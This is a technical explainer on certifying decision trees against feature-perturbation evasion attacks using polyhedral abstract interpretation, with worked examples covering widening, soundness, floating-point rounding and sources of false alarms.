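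In round 3, the real program can't reach any new points, because the budget allows only two uses of rules in total. But the triangle also contains fractional points introduced by the joins. One is (0, 1.5), which lies between (0, 1) and (0, 2). At this point, 6 units of the budget are spent and 4 remain, so it passes the test for rule 2, which moves it to (0, 2.5). Similarly, rule 1 moves (0, 1.25) to (1, 1.25). Joining the resulting points with the triangle gives a larger triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2.5), which is the region 5a + 4b ≤ 10.

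Round 4 and all later rounds change nothing. A point that passes the test for rule 1 has 5a + 4b ≤ 5, and the rule adds 5 to this sum, so the new sum is at most 10. A point that passes the test for rule 2 has a sum of at most 6, and the rule adds 4, so the new sum is again at most 10. The analysis has therefore found the fourth invariant. This invariant allows b = 2.5, although the attacker can use rule 2 only twice.

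The same reasoning gives the number of rounds for other budgets. If the preconditions do not interfere, the counter of a rule with cost k can grow by 1 in each round until it reaches K/k. The rule with the lowest cost, k*, takes the longest, so the region reaches its final size after K/k* rounds, rounded up. One more round confirms that it is stable. For the largest budgets in the ML-Cert experiments, this means 12 rounds of growth for the census data, 8 for the house prices and 30 for the wine data.

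### Widening

Many loops never reach a stable description through joins alone. Calzavara and colleagues give the example of a loop that sets every cell of an array to zero, with an index i that starts at 0 and grows by 1. In the interval domain, the analyser computes the range of i as [0, 0], then [0, 1], [0, 2], and so on. If the analyser has no upper limit for the array's length, this sequence never ends. A widening operator ends the sequence by replacing the growing upper bound with infinity, so i gets the range [0, +∞].

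The standard widening for polyhedra, which also goes back to Cousot and Halbwachs, compares the polyhedra from two successive rounds and essentially keeps only the constraints of the earlier one that the later one still satisfies. The number of constraints can then fall only a finite number of times, so the loop analysis must stop.

Suppose the analyser starts widening after round 2 of the running example, when the region has the constraints a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and a + b ≤ 2. Round 3 produces the corner (0, 2.5), which violates the third constraint, so widening removes that constraint. Widening also discards the new constraint 5a + 4b ≤ 10, because the earlier region did not have it. Only a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 remain, so neither counter has an upper limit.

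Widening keeps the relation K = 10 − 5a − 4b, which holds in both rounds, but drops the lower limit on K, so the attacker's remaining budget can fall below zero without limit. The analyser can still establish that the first feature never rises and the second never falls. This is enough to certify (5, 11), whose second feature stays above 10, but not (8, 8), whose first feature could now drop to any value and cross the threshold of 5. Calzavara and colleagues therefore state that their tool infers the budget invariant only if the analysis reaches a stable result without widening.

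Analysts often recover bounds lost to widening by running the loop's body once more from the widened result and keeping the smaller description. Miné's lecture *Abstract Interpretation III* shows this for a loop that increases I from 1 while I ≤ 1000. Widening gives I the range [1, +∞]. The extra pass applies the test I ≤ 1000 before the increase and restores the upper bound of 1001.

This remedy does not help with the attacker's loop in its original form. If a rule's test fails, the loop continues with the same state. The widened region contains states with a large negative budget, which fail both tests and return unchanged, so the extra pass produces the same unbounded region. If the program instead left the loop whenever a test failed, only states produced by applying a rule would return to the start of the loop. The extra pass from the widened region would then yield the corners in the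 third row of the table, together with (0, 0), and their hull is again 5a + 4b ≤ 10.

*Precise Widening Operators for Convex Polyhedra* (Bagnara, Hill and colleagues, 2003) mentions two other ways to lose less precision. One is to delay the widening and use ordinary joins for the first several rounds. A delay of three rounds is enough in the running example, but the wine data would need 30. The other is to widen "up to" a given set of constraints, which keeps any constraint in the set that both polyhedra satisfy. With K ≥ 0 in the set, comparing rounds 2 and 3 yields 5a + 4b ≤ 10 immediately, however large the budget. Jeannet's manual lists a version of this second technique, widening with thresholds, among Apron's functions.

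### The unrolled program

The loop-free version of the attacker repeats the loop's body twice. The analyser goes through each copy once and joins the three options at the end of the copy. It derives a + b ≤ 1 after the first copy and a + b ≤ 2 after the second. The program then ends, so the fractional points never reach another budget test and b stays at most 2. The analyser doesn't need widening because there is no loop for which it must find a fixpoint.

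So the analysis gives different results for two programs with the same outputs. In the (a, b) plane, the triangle for the loop has an area of 2.5, and the triangle for the unrolled program has an area of 2. The smaller triangle is the tightest possible convex over-approximation, because the attacker can produce the pair at each of its three corners.

Unrolling does not always bring this advantage. With a budget of 20, the loop and the program with five copies both give 5a + 4b ≤ 20. The corners of this region are the origin, (4, 0) and (0, 5), and the attacker can reach all three. With a budget of 12, the program needs three copies because rule 2 uses only 4 units of budget, but the attacker can apply rule 1, which uses 5, only twice. After two copies, the region a + b ≤ 2 includes the point (1.4, 0), which leaves a budget of exactly 5. The third copy can therefore apply rule 1 again and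 move this point to (2.4, 0), past the real limit of two, so the unrolled program is no more precise than the loop.

### From the counters to the features

Tree splits test features and not counters, so the effect on x1′ and x2′ is what counts in the end. One can remove a and b from the four invariants by projection. The first invariant implies a ≥ x1 − x1′ and the second implies b ≥ x2′ − x2. Inserting these lower bounds into the budget constraint gives

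5(x1 − x1′) + 4(x2′ − x2) ≤ 10.

The corresponding inequality for the unrolled program is (x1 − x1′) + (x2′ − x2) ≤ 2. For the instance (6, 8), the possible altered instances then form the following sets.

| Description | Set for (6, 8) | Area | Largest x2′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact set A((6, 8)) | a unit square and two line segments | 1 | 10 |
| Unrolled program | triangle (6, 8), (4, 8), (6, 10) | 2 | 10 |
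| Loop, without widening | triangle (6, 8), (4, 8), (6, 10.5) | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Loop, widened after round 2 | x1′ ≤ 6 and x2′ ≥ 8 | infinite | no limit |

Even the unrolled program gives a set with twice the area of the exact one. The triangle includes both of the unreachable instances from the previous section, (4.5, 8.5) and (5.5, 9.2). Any convex set that contains all the reachable instances must also contain (4.5, 8.5), because it is the midpoint of two of them.

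The loop adds a strip of instances that includes (6, 10.5). The tree has a threshold at x2 = 10, so this small excess can make the leaf for x2 > 10 look reachable when it is not, causing a false alarm. ML-Cert avoids some of these extra points by keeping separate polyhedra for different execution histories, a technique called trace partitioning.

### Whole-number counters

Calzavara and colleagues reason about (6, 8) as if the excess did not exist. They say the test x2′ ≤ 10 always succeeds, because x2′ could exceed 10 only if b were greater than 2, which would violate the budget constraint. This is correct for whole numbers, since b = 3 would cost 12, but over the real numbers b = 2.5 costs exactly 10 and satisfies the constraint. Their conclusion that this instance is unsafe still holds, because the label +1 is also reachable from (6, 8) through x1.

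Whether an analyser finds the tighter limit depends on how its library handles integers, and may also depend on the library's options. In Apron, a program can declare that a variable is an integer. According to Jeannet's manual, libraries need not use this information, and treating integers as real numbers is still a correct approximation.

NewPolka has a function that normalises constraints over integers. The usual way to do this is to divide a constraint by the greatest common divisor of its coefficients and round the constant down. For example, 4b ≤ 10 becomes b ≤ 2.5 and then b ≤ 2. This does not change 5a + 4b ≤ 10, because 5 and 4 have no common divisor greater than 1 and the constant is already whole.

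A stronger method replaces the polyhedron with its integer hull, the convex hull of the whole-number points inside it. *Integer Polyhedra for Program Analysis* (Charles, Howe and King, 2009) gives an algorithm that starts from one whole-number point and grows the hull outwards. For each constraint of the current hull, the algorithm searches the original polyhedron for a whole-number point that violates the constraint. If it finds one, it expands the hull to include that point. Otherwise, the constraint is final.

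In the running example, the hull of the six affordable pairs has the constraint a + b ≤ 2. This constraint is final, because a whole-number pair beyond it would need a + b ≥ 3, and even the cheapest such pair, (0, 3), costs 12, which is too much. If the analyser took the integer hull after each join, round 3 would return to a + b ≤ 2 and the loop would be stable there, with the same limit as in the unrolled program. However, Charles and colleagues point out that computing the integer hull is NP-hard in general, so this is practical only for problems of limited size. They suggest stopping early when necessary, since the constraints already final describe a set that contains the whole hull.

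For an attacker with a budget, a correction that needs less computation removes the excess in x2′. The analyser can use the library to find the largest value of each counter in the final polyhedron, round it down, and add the result as an upper bound on that counter. This takes only one linear optimisation per rule. Here the largest value of b is 2.5, so the analyser adds b ≤ 2, and x2′ can no longer exceed 10 for the instance (6, 8). The corrected region still contains fractional pairs outside the integer hull, such as (0.4, 2).

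## From the polyhedron to a certificate, and why the certificate is sound

The polyhedron from the attacker's program relates original instances to their altered versions, and it does not depend on the tree. TreeCert and ML-Cert therefore compute it once and reuse it for the whole test set. As *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* describes, one module analyses the attacker while x1 and x2 are still unknown. A separate module takes the resulting invariants and the tree, and for each test instance it

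1. adds the instance's values to the invariants as equations, such as x1 = 6 and x2 = 8;
2. sends the resulting polyhedron through the tests of the tree;
3. collects the labels of all leaves that the polyhedron reaches.

The instance gets a certificate if the correct label is the only one in the collection. ML-Cert keeps several polyhedra, one for each combination of features that the attacker can change. Calzavara and colleagues note that the equations immediately rule out the polyhedra that do not apply to the instance.

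### Which leaves the polyhedron reaches

Each leaf of the tree corresponds to a box in the space of altered instances, and the leaf counts as reachable if the polyhedron and the box share a point. Both are defined by linear inequalities, so the analyser tests whether the combined inequalities have a solution. This is a linear feasibility problem, which standard methods such as the simplex algorithm solve.

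Take the instance (8, 7), which the example tree labels −1. With a and b again counting the uses of the two rules, its polyhedron is

8 − a ≤ x1′ ≤ 8, 7 ≤ x2′ ≤ 7 + b, a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0, 5a + 4b ≤ 10.

One leaf with the label +1 has the box x1′ ≤ 5 and x2′ ≤ 10. To show that the polyhedron misses this box, multiply four of the inequalities by suitable numbers and add them up:

| Inequality | Multiplier | Result |
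|---|---|---|
| 8 − a ≤ x1′ | 5 | 40 − 5a ≤ 5x1′ |
| x1′ ≤ 5 | 5 | 5x1′ ≤ 25 |
| 5a + 4b ≤ 10 | 1 | 5a + 4b ≤ 10 |
| 0 ≤ b | 4 | 0 ≤ 4b |
| Sum | | 40 ≤ 35 |

All variables cancel and leave a false statement, so no point satisfies all the inequalities. By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist for every system of linear inequalities that has no solution. The other leaf labeled +1 requires x2′ > 10, hence b > 3, which would put the cost above 12. Only the leaf labeled −1 remains, so (8, 7) gets a certificate.

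For (6, 8), the first inequality becomes 6 − a ≤ x1′, so x1′ can reach 5 when a = 1 and b = 0. The polyhedron therefore meets the box of a leaf labelled +1, and (6, 8) gets no certificate. This refusal is justified because (5, 8) is a real attack.

Confirming an attack requires a run of the perturbation program that ends at the altered instance. A common point alone is not enough, because a solver could also return (4.5, 8.5), with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, which lies in the same box but which the attacker cannot reach.

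### Why the tree adds no imprecision

To avoid testing every leaf separately, the analyser starts at the root with the whole polyhedron. At each split, it adds the constraint xf′ ≤ v on the left branch and xf′ > v on the right. If the polyhedron becomes empty at a node, the analyser can skip everything below it.

Branches of a decision tree never rejoin, because each ends in its own prediction. The analyser therefore only intersects polyhedra with half-spaces, which is exact, and never replaces a union with its convex hull. For a single tree, the second stage finds exactly the leaves whose boxes meet the polyhedron. The points that cause false alarms were already in the polyhedron before this stage began.

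One exception arises when NewPolka's option for strict inequalities is off, because the analyser then has to replace x2′ > 10 with x2′ ≥ 10. For an instance such as (8, 7.5), the polyhedron allows b = 2.5, so x2′ can reach 10 but not exceed it. The replacement makes the leaf for x2 > 10 look reachable, so the instance doesn't get the certificate it would get with strict inequalities.

### The soundness argument

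Suppose the analysis of an instance x reaches only leaves labeled y, and let z be any instance in A(x). The following steps show that the tree assigns y to z.

1. Some run of the perturbation program starts at x and returns z, because the program's possible outputs on x are exactly the members of A(x).
2. The final state of this run lies in the polyhedron from the attacker analysis. That analysis begins with a polyhedron that contains the state before the loop, and each of its operations covers the corresponding program step. It stops only when one more round of the loop cannot leave the polyhedron. The run's state therefore stays inside after one round, after two, and after any number of rounds.
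3. The run started at x, so its final state also satisfies the equations for x.
4. On its way through the tree, z satisfies the constraint that the analyser adds at each split along the path. The polyhedron that arrives at z's leaf still contains the final state, so it is not empty, and the analyser counts the leaf as reachable.
5. The label of this leaf is t(z). Since every reachable leaf has the label y, t(z) = y.

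A run that never ends returns no altered instance, so it cannot be an attack.

Each polyhedron must be large enough for the argument to hold, but it need not be tight. Fouilhé, Monniaux and Périn (2013), in *Efficient Generation of Correctness Certificates for the Abstract Domain of Polyhedra*, state what each operation must therefore guarantee. The result of a join must contain both inputs, and an intersection must keep every point that the two polyhedra share. When the inclusion test reports that one polyhedron lies inside another, this must be true. Widening needs no such guarantee, because the inclusion test checks its result before the loop analysis ends. A faulty widening can make the analysis useless or keep it from stopping, but it cannot produce a false certificate.

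### An upper bound on the loss under attack

The verdicts on individual instances add up to a bound for the test set. Define a new classifier t# that gives the correct label to every instance with a certificate and a wrong label to all others. Its error rate L(t#, D) is the share of the test set without a certificate. By the soundness argument, no instance that the attacker can push to a wrong label has a certificate, so L(t#, D) includes every instance that counts towards the loss under attack LA(t, D). The attacker may also leave an instance unchanged, which gives a lower bound:

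L(t, D) ≤ LA(t, D) ≤ L(t#, D).

Suppose the test set contains (6, 8), (8, 7) and (8, 7.5), with true label −1, and (5, 11), with true label +1. The tree classifies all four correctly, so its ordinary error rate is 0. The attacker can change the prediction only for (6, 8), so the loss under attack is 1/4. An analyser without strict inequalities also fails to certify (8, 7.5), so its upper bound on this loss is 2/4.

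Computing the bound does not require listing the possible attacks. The bound holds for the error rate and for any other loss that depends only on the number of wrong predictions. A loss that also depends on the model's confidence would need a separate argument.

### The attacker and the arithmetic

The proof covers only the attacker defined in the program. For example, the certificate for (8, 7) is valid for a budget of 10, but with a budget of 15 the attacker can apply r1 three times and reach (5, 7), which has the label +1. Analyzing the program also cannot detect a rule that its author forgot to include.

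The proof also assumes exact real numbers, while computers round. Two studies show that this rounding can invalidate guarantees from neural network verifiers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradicted a verifier's claims of robustness. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the precision or the order of the computer's additions. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound the output of these networks as deployed, even those that correctly bound it in exact arithmetic.

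A single decision tree is less exposed to rounding errors because it only compares features with thresholds and adds nothing up, but rounding can still change the result of a comparison. Calzavara and colleagues train their trees with sklearn, which converts inputs to 32-bit numbers, according to its documentation of *DecisionTreeClassifier*. Near 5, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000005 apart. Suppose the attacker in the running example has a budget of only 5 and attacks the instance (6.0000002, 8). In exact arithmetic, x1 can fall only to 5.0000002, which exceeds 5, so the instance gets a certificate. But the deployed tree rounds 5.0000002 to 5 and predicts +1.

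Such near misses are rare in most data but can be common when features and thresholds fall on the same values. The tutorial *Issues when switching to float* gives an example with rounded features, using ONNX, a format for transferring models between software libraries. The predictions of the original regression tree and its converted version differed by up to 191 on a test instance. When both versions scaled the features in 64-bit numbers and converted them to 32 bits just before the tree, the largest difference fell to 0.00002.

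One remedy is for the verifier to use the same arithmetic as the model. VoTE, the tool Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) present in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, uses 32-bit numbers to match scikit-learn. For a single tree, another remedy is to keep the exact analysis and shift the thresholds slightly. Rounding can make two different numbers equal but never reverses their order, so the test "x1 rounded to 32 bits is at most 5" is equivalent to an exact test with a threshold just above 5.

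The analyser must not round in the wrong direction either. For intervals, *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) uses a method by Miné that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. According to *Applications of Polyhedral Computations to the Analysis and Verification*, the first polyhedra libraries, released in 1995, stored coefficients as machine integers, which could overflow without warning. NewPolka supports coefficients of unlimited size.

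### Bugs in the translator and the polyhedra library

A certificate also depends on the software that produces it, and a small error in the script that translates the rules and the model into Java can invalidate it. If the script wrote x1 < 5 instead of x1 ≤ 5, the analysis would certify (6, 8) against an attacker with a budget of 5, although this attacker can reach (5, 8). Running the original tree and its translation on the same instances would reveal many such errors if some instances lie exactly on the thresholds.

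The polyhedra library is much larger and harder to check. Fouilhé and colleagues note that a comparable library, the Parma Polyhedra Library, has 260,000 lines of C++. They think that library and Apron probably still contain bugs, despite their developers' care. *Checkification* (2025) tested another analyser's abstract domains against actual program runs. It found bugs in the analyser's experimental domains, including its version of polyhedra, but none in the most mature ones.

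A library bug that drops a corner from a polyhedron threatens soundness, whereas one that adds a superfluous corner only enlarges the polyhedron and risks a false alarm. In the running example, the possible values of a and b form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2.5). Without the corner (2, 0), only the points with a = 0 would remain, as if the attacker could never use r1. The analysis would then certify the instance (6, 7), even though the attacker can turn it into (5, 7).

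Fouilhé and colleagues reduce the code that users have to trust. Their library lets an ordinary, unverified solver find the multipliers from Farkas' lemma. A small checker, which they proved correct in the proof assistant Coq, then multiplies the inequalities by them and adds the results, as in the table for (8, 7). The same approach could cover a complete robustness certificate. The checker would confirm that the starting state satisfies the attacker's invariants, that one round of the loop preserves them, and that the invariants exclude every leaf with a wrong label. TreeCert and ML-Cert report only a verdict for each instance, so their users have to trust Polka.

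Multipliers can be used to check statements about inequalities, but Polka also converts inequalities into corners. *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration* (Allamigeon, Id-Sahra and Strub, 2026) addresses this step for bounded polyhedra. An ordinary program computes the list of corners, and a checker in Rocq (formerly Coq) confirms that none is missing. The checker uses the fact that a list is complete exactly when, in every direction, one of the listed points lies farthest. Checking a list is typically 1.5 to more than 5 times as fast as computing it with lrslib, a leading program for the task.

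This makes it realistic to check the conversion every time, but two gaps remain. The checker's mathematical criterion has so far been proved only on paper, because Rocq's libraries lack the necessary topology. An attacker's polyhedron is unbounded as long as x1 and x2 are unknown, so one would first have to reduce it to the bounded case.

### Resilience

A certificate for one instance says nothing about the next one. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, argue that this makes robustness on a test set a misleading measure, since slightly different instances might have given a much worse result. They distinguish three properties of a classifier g at an instance x:

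- g is stable on x if g(z) = g(x) for every z in A(x);
- g is robust on x if it is stable on x and g(x) is the correct label;
- g is resilient on x if it is robust on x and stable on every instance in a neighbourhood N(x).

In the experiments, N(x) contains all instances that differ from x by at most ε in each feature. Resilience requires only stability on the neighbours, because their correct labels are unknown.

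In the running example, the tree is robust on (8, 8) but not resilient there for any ε above 0. It is robust because the attacker can lower x1 only to 6 and raise x2 only to 10. But from (8, 8.01) the attacker can reach (8, 10.01), which has the label +1, and similar neighbours exist arbitrarily close to (8, 8). On (8, 7), the tree is resilient for every ε below 1.

Verifying resilience requires proving stability for infinitely many neighbours. Calzavara and colleagues do this by analysing only the tree and the attacker, without test data. Their attacker can change each feature at most once, without preconditions, by an amount from a fixed interval. Each change uses a fixed amount of a total budget. The analysis works down from the root and records which original instances can reach each node, where the attacker can move them, and how much of the budget that uses.

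An attacker of this kind targets the example tree with a budget of 5. It can either lower x1 by up to 1 at a cost of 5 or raise x2 by up to 1 at a cost of 4. The analysis gives the following result at the leaves.

| Leaf | Label | Instances that arrive unaltered | Instances that the attacker can move there |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 5, x2 ≤ 10 | +1 | x1 ≤ 5, x2 ≤ 10 | 5 < x1 ≤ 6, x2 ≤ 10 |
| x1 > 5, x2 ≤ 10 | −1 | x1 > 5, x2 ≤ 10 | none |
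| x2 > 10 | +1 | x2 > 10 | 9 < x2 ≤ 10 |

The tree may be unstable on any instance that reaches one leaf unaltered but that the attacker can move to a leaf with a different label. In this example, these instances form the region where x1 > 5, x2 ≤ 10, and either x1 ≤ 6 or x2 > 9. Calzavara and colleagues prove that the region found this way contains every unstable instance. The classifier is therefore resilient on x if it is robust on x and N(x) lies entirely outside the region. The share of test instances that pass this check is a lower bound on resilience.

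They tested the method on three public data sets with features scaled to the range from 0 to 1, and let the attacker change one feature. From each test set they made 100 variants by replacing every instance with a random neighbour. For an ordinary group of seven trees on the diabetes data, with ε = 0.04, robustness was 0.649 on the original test set and ranged from 0.630 to 0.701 across the variants.

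They then combined the worst neighbours found for each instance into a single test set. The table shows some of the larger gaps for single trees. The trees in the last row come from TREANT, which trains for robustness.

| Data and tree | ε | Accuracy | Robustness | Robustness on the unlucky set | Lower bound on resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, ordinary, depth 7 | 0.01 | 0.727 | 0.610 | 0.539 | 0.539 |
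| Cod-RNA, ordinary, depth 5 | 0.01 | 0.874 | 0.433 | 0.334 | 0.330 |
| Breast cancer, ordinary, depth 5 | 0.05 | 0.956 | 0.911 | 0.874 | 0.874 |
| Breast cancer, TREANT, depth 5 | 0.05 | 0.956 | 0.941 | 0.793 | 0.793 |

The last two columns nearly agree, so the low resilience comes mostly from real attacks on neighbouring instances rather than from imprecision in the analysis. On the breast cancer data, the TREANT tree is more robust than the ordinary one but less resilient. An ordinary tree of depth 3 for the diabetes data shows no gap between robustness and resilience, as all the measures of both were 0.623.

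Robustness is an average over instances, just like accuracy, so a random test set can be used to estimate it for the whole population with a margin of error. The critique goes too far if it implies that a test set provides no information about other data. The diabetes test set has only about 150 instances, so the margin is about 0.08 in either direction, which covers the range from 0.630 to 0.701. Resilience adds a guarantee for individual instances whose recorded values might easily have been slightly different. However, its neighbourhood is again a distance ball, which suits tabular data poorly.

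Calzavara and colleagues leave rewriting rules to future work. But the polyhedron from TreeCert's first stage covers all starting values of x1 and x2, so one could replace an instance's equations with ranges. For (8, 7) and ε = 0.4, the constraints would be 7.6 ≤ x1 ≤ 8.4 and 6.6 ≤ x2 ≤ 7.4. Reaching the label +1 would require a ≥ 2.6 or b > 2.6, and either would cost more than 10, so a single analysis would certify the whole neighbourhood.

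An operator could also run the second stage on each new instance as it arrives, but that instance may already be the result of an attack. Suppose an applicant whose true values are (6, 8) submits (5, 8). The tree predicts +1 and is stable there, because the attacker can only lower x1 and raise x2, and neither changes the label. Checking the submitted instance would therefore not reveal the attack. To find out whether an attack could have changed the label, the operator would have to fix the altered values at (5, 8), leave the original ones free, and test whether the polyhedron contains an original instance with the label −1. In this example, it contains one at (6, 8).

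## Why some robust inputs are not certified

Several steps of the analysis can add instances that the attacker cannot produce. These extra instances can cause false alarms, and the remedy depends on which step added them. The examples in this section are again hand calculations, not output from TreeCert or ML-Cert. Unless stated otherwise, they use the running tree and attacker, with a budget of 10.

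### Fractional rule counts

The tree assigns −1 to the instance (8, 8). Two uses of r1 lower x1 only to 6, and two uses of r2 raise x2 only to 10, so the attacker cannot reach either leaf labelled +1. But the loop analysis treats the rule counts as real numbers, which allows two and a half uses of r2, so x2′ can be 10.5. The analysis therefore treats the leaf for x2 > 10 as reachable and does not certify (8, 8). The same imprecision does not affect the result for (6, 8), which is unsafe anyway.

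The affected instances form a band. If x1 > 7, the attacker cannot bring x1 down to 5, so only the line x2 = 10 matters. The attacker can really cross that line from any x2 between 8 and 10, while the analysis lets the attacker cross it from anything above 7.5. Every instance with x1 > 7 and 7.5 < x2 ≤ 8 is therefore a false alarm. For a rule with cost k that changes a feature by at most δ, the width of the band is

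(K/k − ⌊K/k⌋) · δ,

which here is (2.5 − 2) · 1 = 0.5. The band disappears when the cost divides the budget. In the experiments with TreeCert and ML-Cert, all budgets are multiples of 10 and all costs are 2, 5 or 10, so the budget constraint alone could not have caused false alarms of this kind.

Unrolling the loop removes the problem for (8, 8), because analyzing two copies of the loop body gives a + b ≤ 2, so x2′ ≤ 10. Rounding the largest value of b down to 2 also removes it. Both remedies need strict inequalities, because x2′ can still reach exactly 10.

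### Convex hulls

Unrolling does not help with the next false alarm, which needs a different tree:

```
if x1 <= 4.9:
    if x2 <= 8.2:  predict -1
    else:          predict +1
else:              predict -1
```

This tree assigns −1 to (6, 8). To get the label +1, the attacker would have to lower x1 by at least 1.1, which takes two uses of r1 and the whole budget. That leaves no budget for raising x2, which stays at 8, so (6, 8) is robust.

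The analysis of the unrolled program nevertheless reaches the leaf labelled +1, for example at (4.5, 8.4). The attacker cannot produce this instance, since that would take two uses of r1 and one of r2, at a cost of 14. But it is a weighted average of three instances the attacker can produce, namely (4, 8), (5, 9) and (6, 8), with weights 0.55, 0.4 and 0.05. Every convex set containing those three also contains (4.5, 8.4), so no single polyhedron can certify (6, 8) for this tree.

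The running tree never causes this problem for an instance labelled −1, because the region it labels −1 (x1 > 5 and x2 ≤ 10) is convex. If all reachable instances lie inside a convex region, so does their convex hull. In the second tree, the region labelled −1 is L-shaped, so the hull can cut across the inner corner of the L and include points outside the region.

An analysis can be complete, in the sense used in abstract interpretation, and still raise this false alarm. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) defines an abstract computation as complete if its result is the best description of the exact result that the domain can express. *Elusive but Coverable* (Carpenter and Giacobazzi, 2026) studies a local version, which requires this only for one given set of inputs. The unrolled attacker meets the local condition at (6, 8), since the triangle that the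 analysis computes is exactly the convex hull of A((6, 8)). *Elusive but Coverable* says that completeness rules out false alarms, but that holds only if the domain can also express the property to be proved, and a polyhedron cannot express an L-shaped region.

The same definition can also measure imprecision. An analysis is ε-partially complete if its result is always within ε of the best description. Campion and colleagues give several distances, including one that counts the extra elements in the larger set. A polyhedron usually has infinitely many extra points, but in two dimensions we can compare areas instead. For (6, 8), the best polyhedron has area 2. The analysis gives an area of 2 for the unrolled program, an imprecision of 0, and 2.5 for the loop, an imprecision of 0.5.

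Such a number does not reliably predict whether a particular input will be certified. The loop analysis has an excess area of 0.5 at both (8, 8) and (8, 7), but it certifies (8, 7) and not (8, 8). The theorems in *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* also bound the imprecision of the best approximation that a domain allows, and an actual analyser may be less precise.

To certify (6, 8) for the second tree, the analyser has to keep more than one polyhedron, and one for each pair of rule counts is enough. Only the pair with two uses of r1 and none of r2 allows x1′ ≤ 4.9, and for that pair x2′ = 8, so the label is −1.

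### Forgotten preconditions

Suppose the budget is 30 and the instance is (20, 4). Neither rule applies, because r1 requires x1 to lie in [0, 10] and r2 requires x2 to lie in [5, 10]. The attacker can change nothing, and the running tree's prediction of −1 is safe. But if the analyser keeps a single polyhedron for the attacker, its summary is

5(x1 − x1′) + 4(x2′ − x2) ≤ 30,

with x1′ ≤ x1 and x2′ ≥ x2. This allows x2′ = 4 + 7.5 = 11.5, which is above the threshold of 10. Whole-number counts do not help, since seven uses of r2 would still give x2′ = 11.

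The preconditions disappear because TreeCert analyses the attacker before it knows the instance. At the start of the loop, x2 can have any value, and x2′ = x2. After one use of r2, x2 must lie between 5 and 10. The join of these two descriptions also contains weighted averages of states that belong to different instances. Take a state with x2 = 5, x2′ = 6 and b = 1, and another with x2 = x2′ = −95 and b = 0. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, their average is

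x2 = 4, x2′ = 4.99, b = 0.99.

An instance with x2 = 4 now appears to have risen by 0.99, although r2 cannot change it. More extreme choices of the second state bring the apparent rise arbitrarily close to 1, so a closed polyhedron must include 1 itself, and the condition 5 ≤ x2 ≤ 10 is lost entirely.

The error grows with the budget. With a budget of 10, the summary lets x2 rise only from 4 to 6.5, so the instance is still certified even though the analysis drops the precondition. The false alarm appears when 4 + K/4 exceeds 10, which happens for budgets K above 24.

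One way to avoid the false alarm is to analyse the attacker again for every test instance. If the analysis starts from x1 = 20 and x2 = 4, both of the attacker's tests fail and the state never changes. But this would mean repeating the loop analysis thousands of times. ML-Cert instead analyses the attacker once and avoids the false alarm through trace partitioning, which keeps separate abstract states for different execution histories.

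Calzavara and colleagues illustrate the idea with a program that sets i to 1 if j > 0 and to −1 otherwise. The analyser keeps one state with j > 0 and i = 1 and another with j ≤ 0 and i = −1, instead of joining the two values of i into the range [−1, 1].

For the attacker, ML-Cert partitions at the program points that modify a feature. Two rules give four cases, shown here for a budget of 30, and the counters a and b are non-negative in all four.

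| x1 starts in [0, 10] | x2 starts in [5, 10] | First feature | Second feature | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | x1′ = x1 | x2′ = x2 | unused |
| yes | no | x1 − a ≤ x1′ ≤ x1 | x2′ = x2 | 5a ≤ 30 |
| no | yes | x1′ = x1 | x2 ≤ x2′ ≤ x2 + b | 4b ≤ 30 |
| yes | yes | x1 − a ≤ x1′ ≤ x1 | x2 ≤ x2′ ≤ x2 + b | 5a + 4b ≤ 30 |

When the analyser adds the equations x1 = 20 and x2 = 4, the last three cases become contradictory and are eliminated. The first case leaves (20, 4) unchanged, so the analyser certifies the instance. In ML-Cert's experiments, partitioning reduced the number of false alarms for decision trees on the house and wine data.

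A merged analysis can certify the instance (5, 11), although Calzavara and colleagues present it as one that requires trace partitioning. As they point out, the merged analysis cannot rule out that r2 applies, but r2 only raises x2, so x2′ stays above 10 and the label stays +1. Even if r2 could also lower x2, the first feature would remain at or below 5, where the tree predicts +1 for every value of x2.

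If r2 could change x2 by any amount in [−1, 1], the instance (8, 11) would be a robust input that a merged analysis fails to certify. The true attacker still could not change x2, because 11 lies outside [5, 10]. With a budget of 10, however, the merged analysis would let x2′ fall to 8.5 while x1′ stayed at 8, and would reach the leaf labelled −1. With partitioning, x2′ would stay at 11 and the label would certainly be +1.

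These four cases do not remove the false alarm at (4.5, 8.4). The instance (6, 8) satisfies both preconditions, so it belongs to the last case, which still has a single polyhedron. A finer partition would help, but even the split by preconditions can produce 2^n cases for n rules, or 16 for the four rules in each experiment. The split also works best when each feature has its own rule. If a third rule could raise x2 from 4 to 5, r2 would apply afterwards, and the starting value of x2 alone would no longer determine which rules the attacker can use.

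### Widening

The polyhedra domain can express the budget constraint 5a + 4b ≤ 10 because it is a linear inequality, but an analysis with widening may still lose it. *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (Monniaux, 2022) distinguishes this kind of failure, where the domain contains a suitable invariant but the search does not find it, from cases where no element of the domain is precise enough, as with the L-shaped region.

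The instance (8, 7) is an example of the second kind. The loop analysis certifies this instance if it reaches a stable result using joins alone, but not if it starts widening after round 2, because widening removes the counters' upper bounds.

Widening can also produce an unexpectedly worse result when the analyser has more information about a program's starting values. Monniaux describes a loop that moves an index i through a circular array, starting at 0 and returning to 0 after 42. An interval analysis with widening can lose the upper limit, even though the domain contains the interval [0, 42]. If the programmer specifies only that i starts between 0 and 42, the analyser finds the limit at once, because a pass through the loop adds no new values.

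The same thing happens with the attacker in the running example. If the analyser starts from every state that satisfies the four attacker invariants, including states where the attacker has already spent part of the budget, one round of the loop adds no new states. The analyser therefore never widens, and it certifies (8, 7). If it starts from the true initial state, with a = b = 0, it needs several rounds, so it widens and fails to certify the input.

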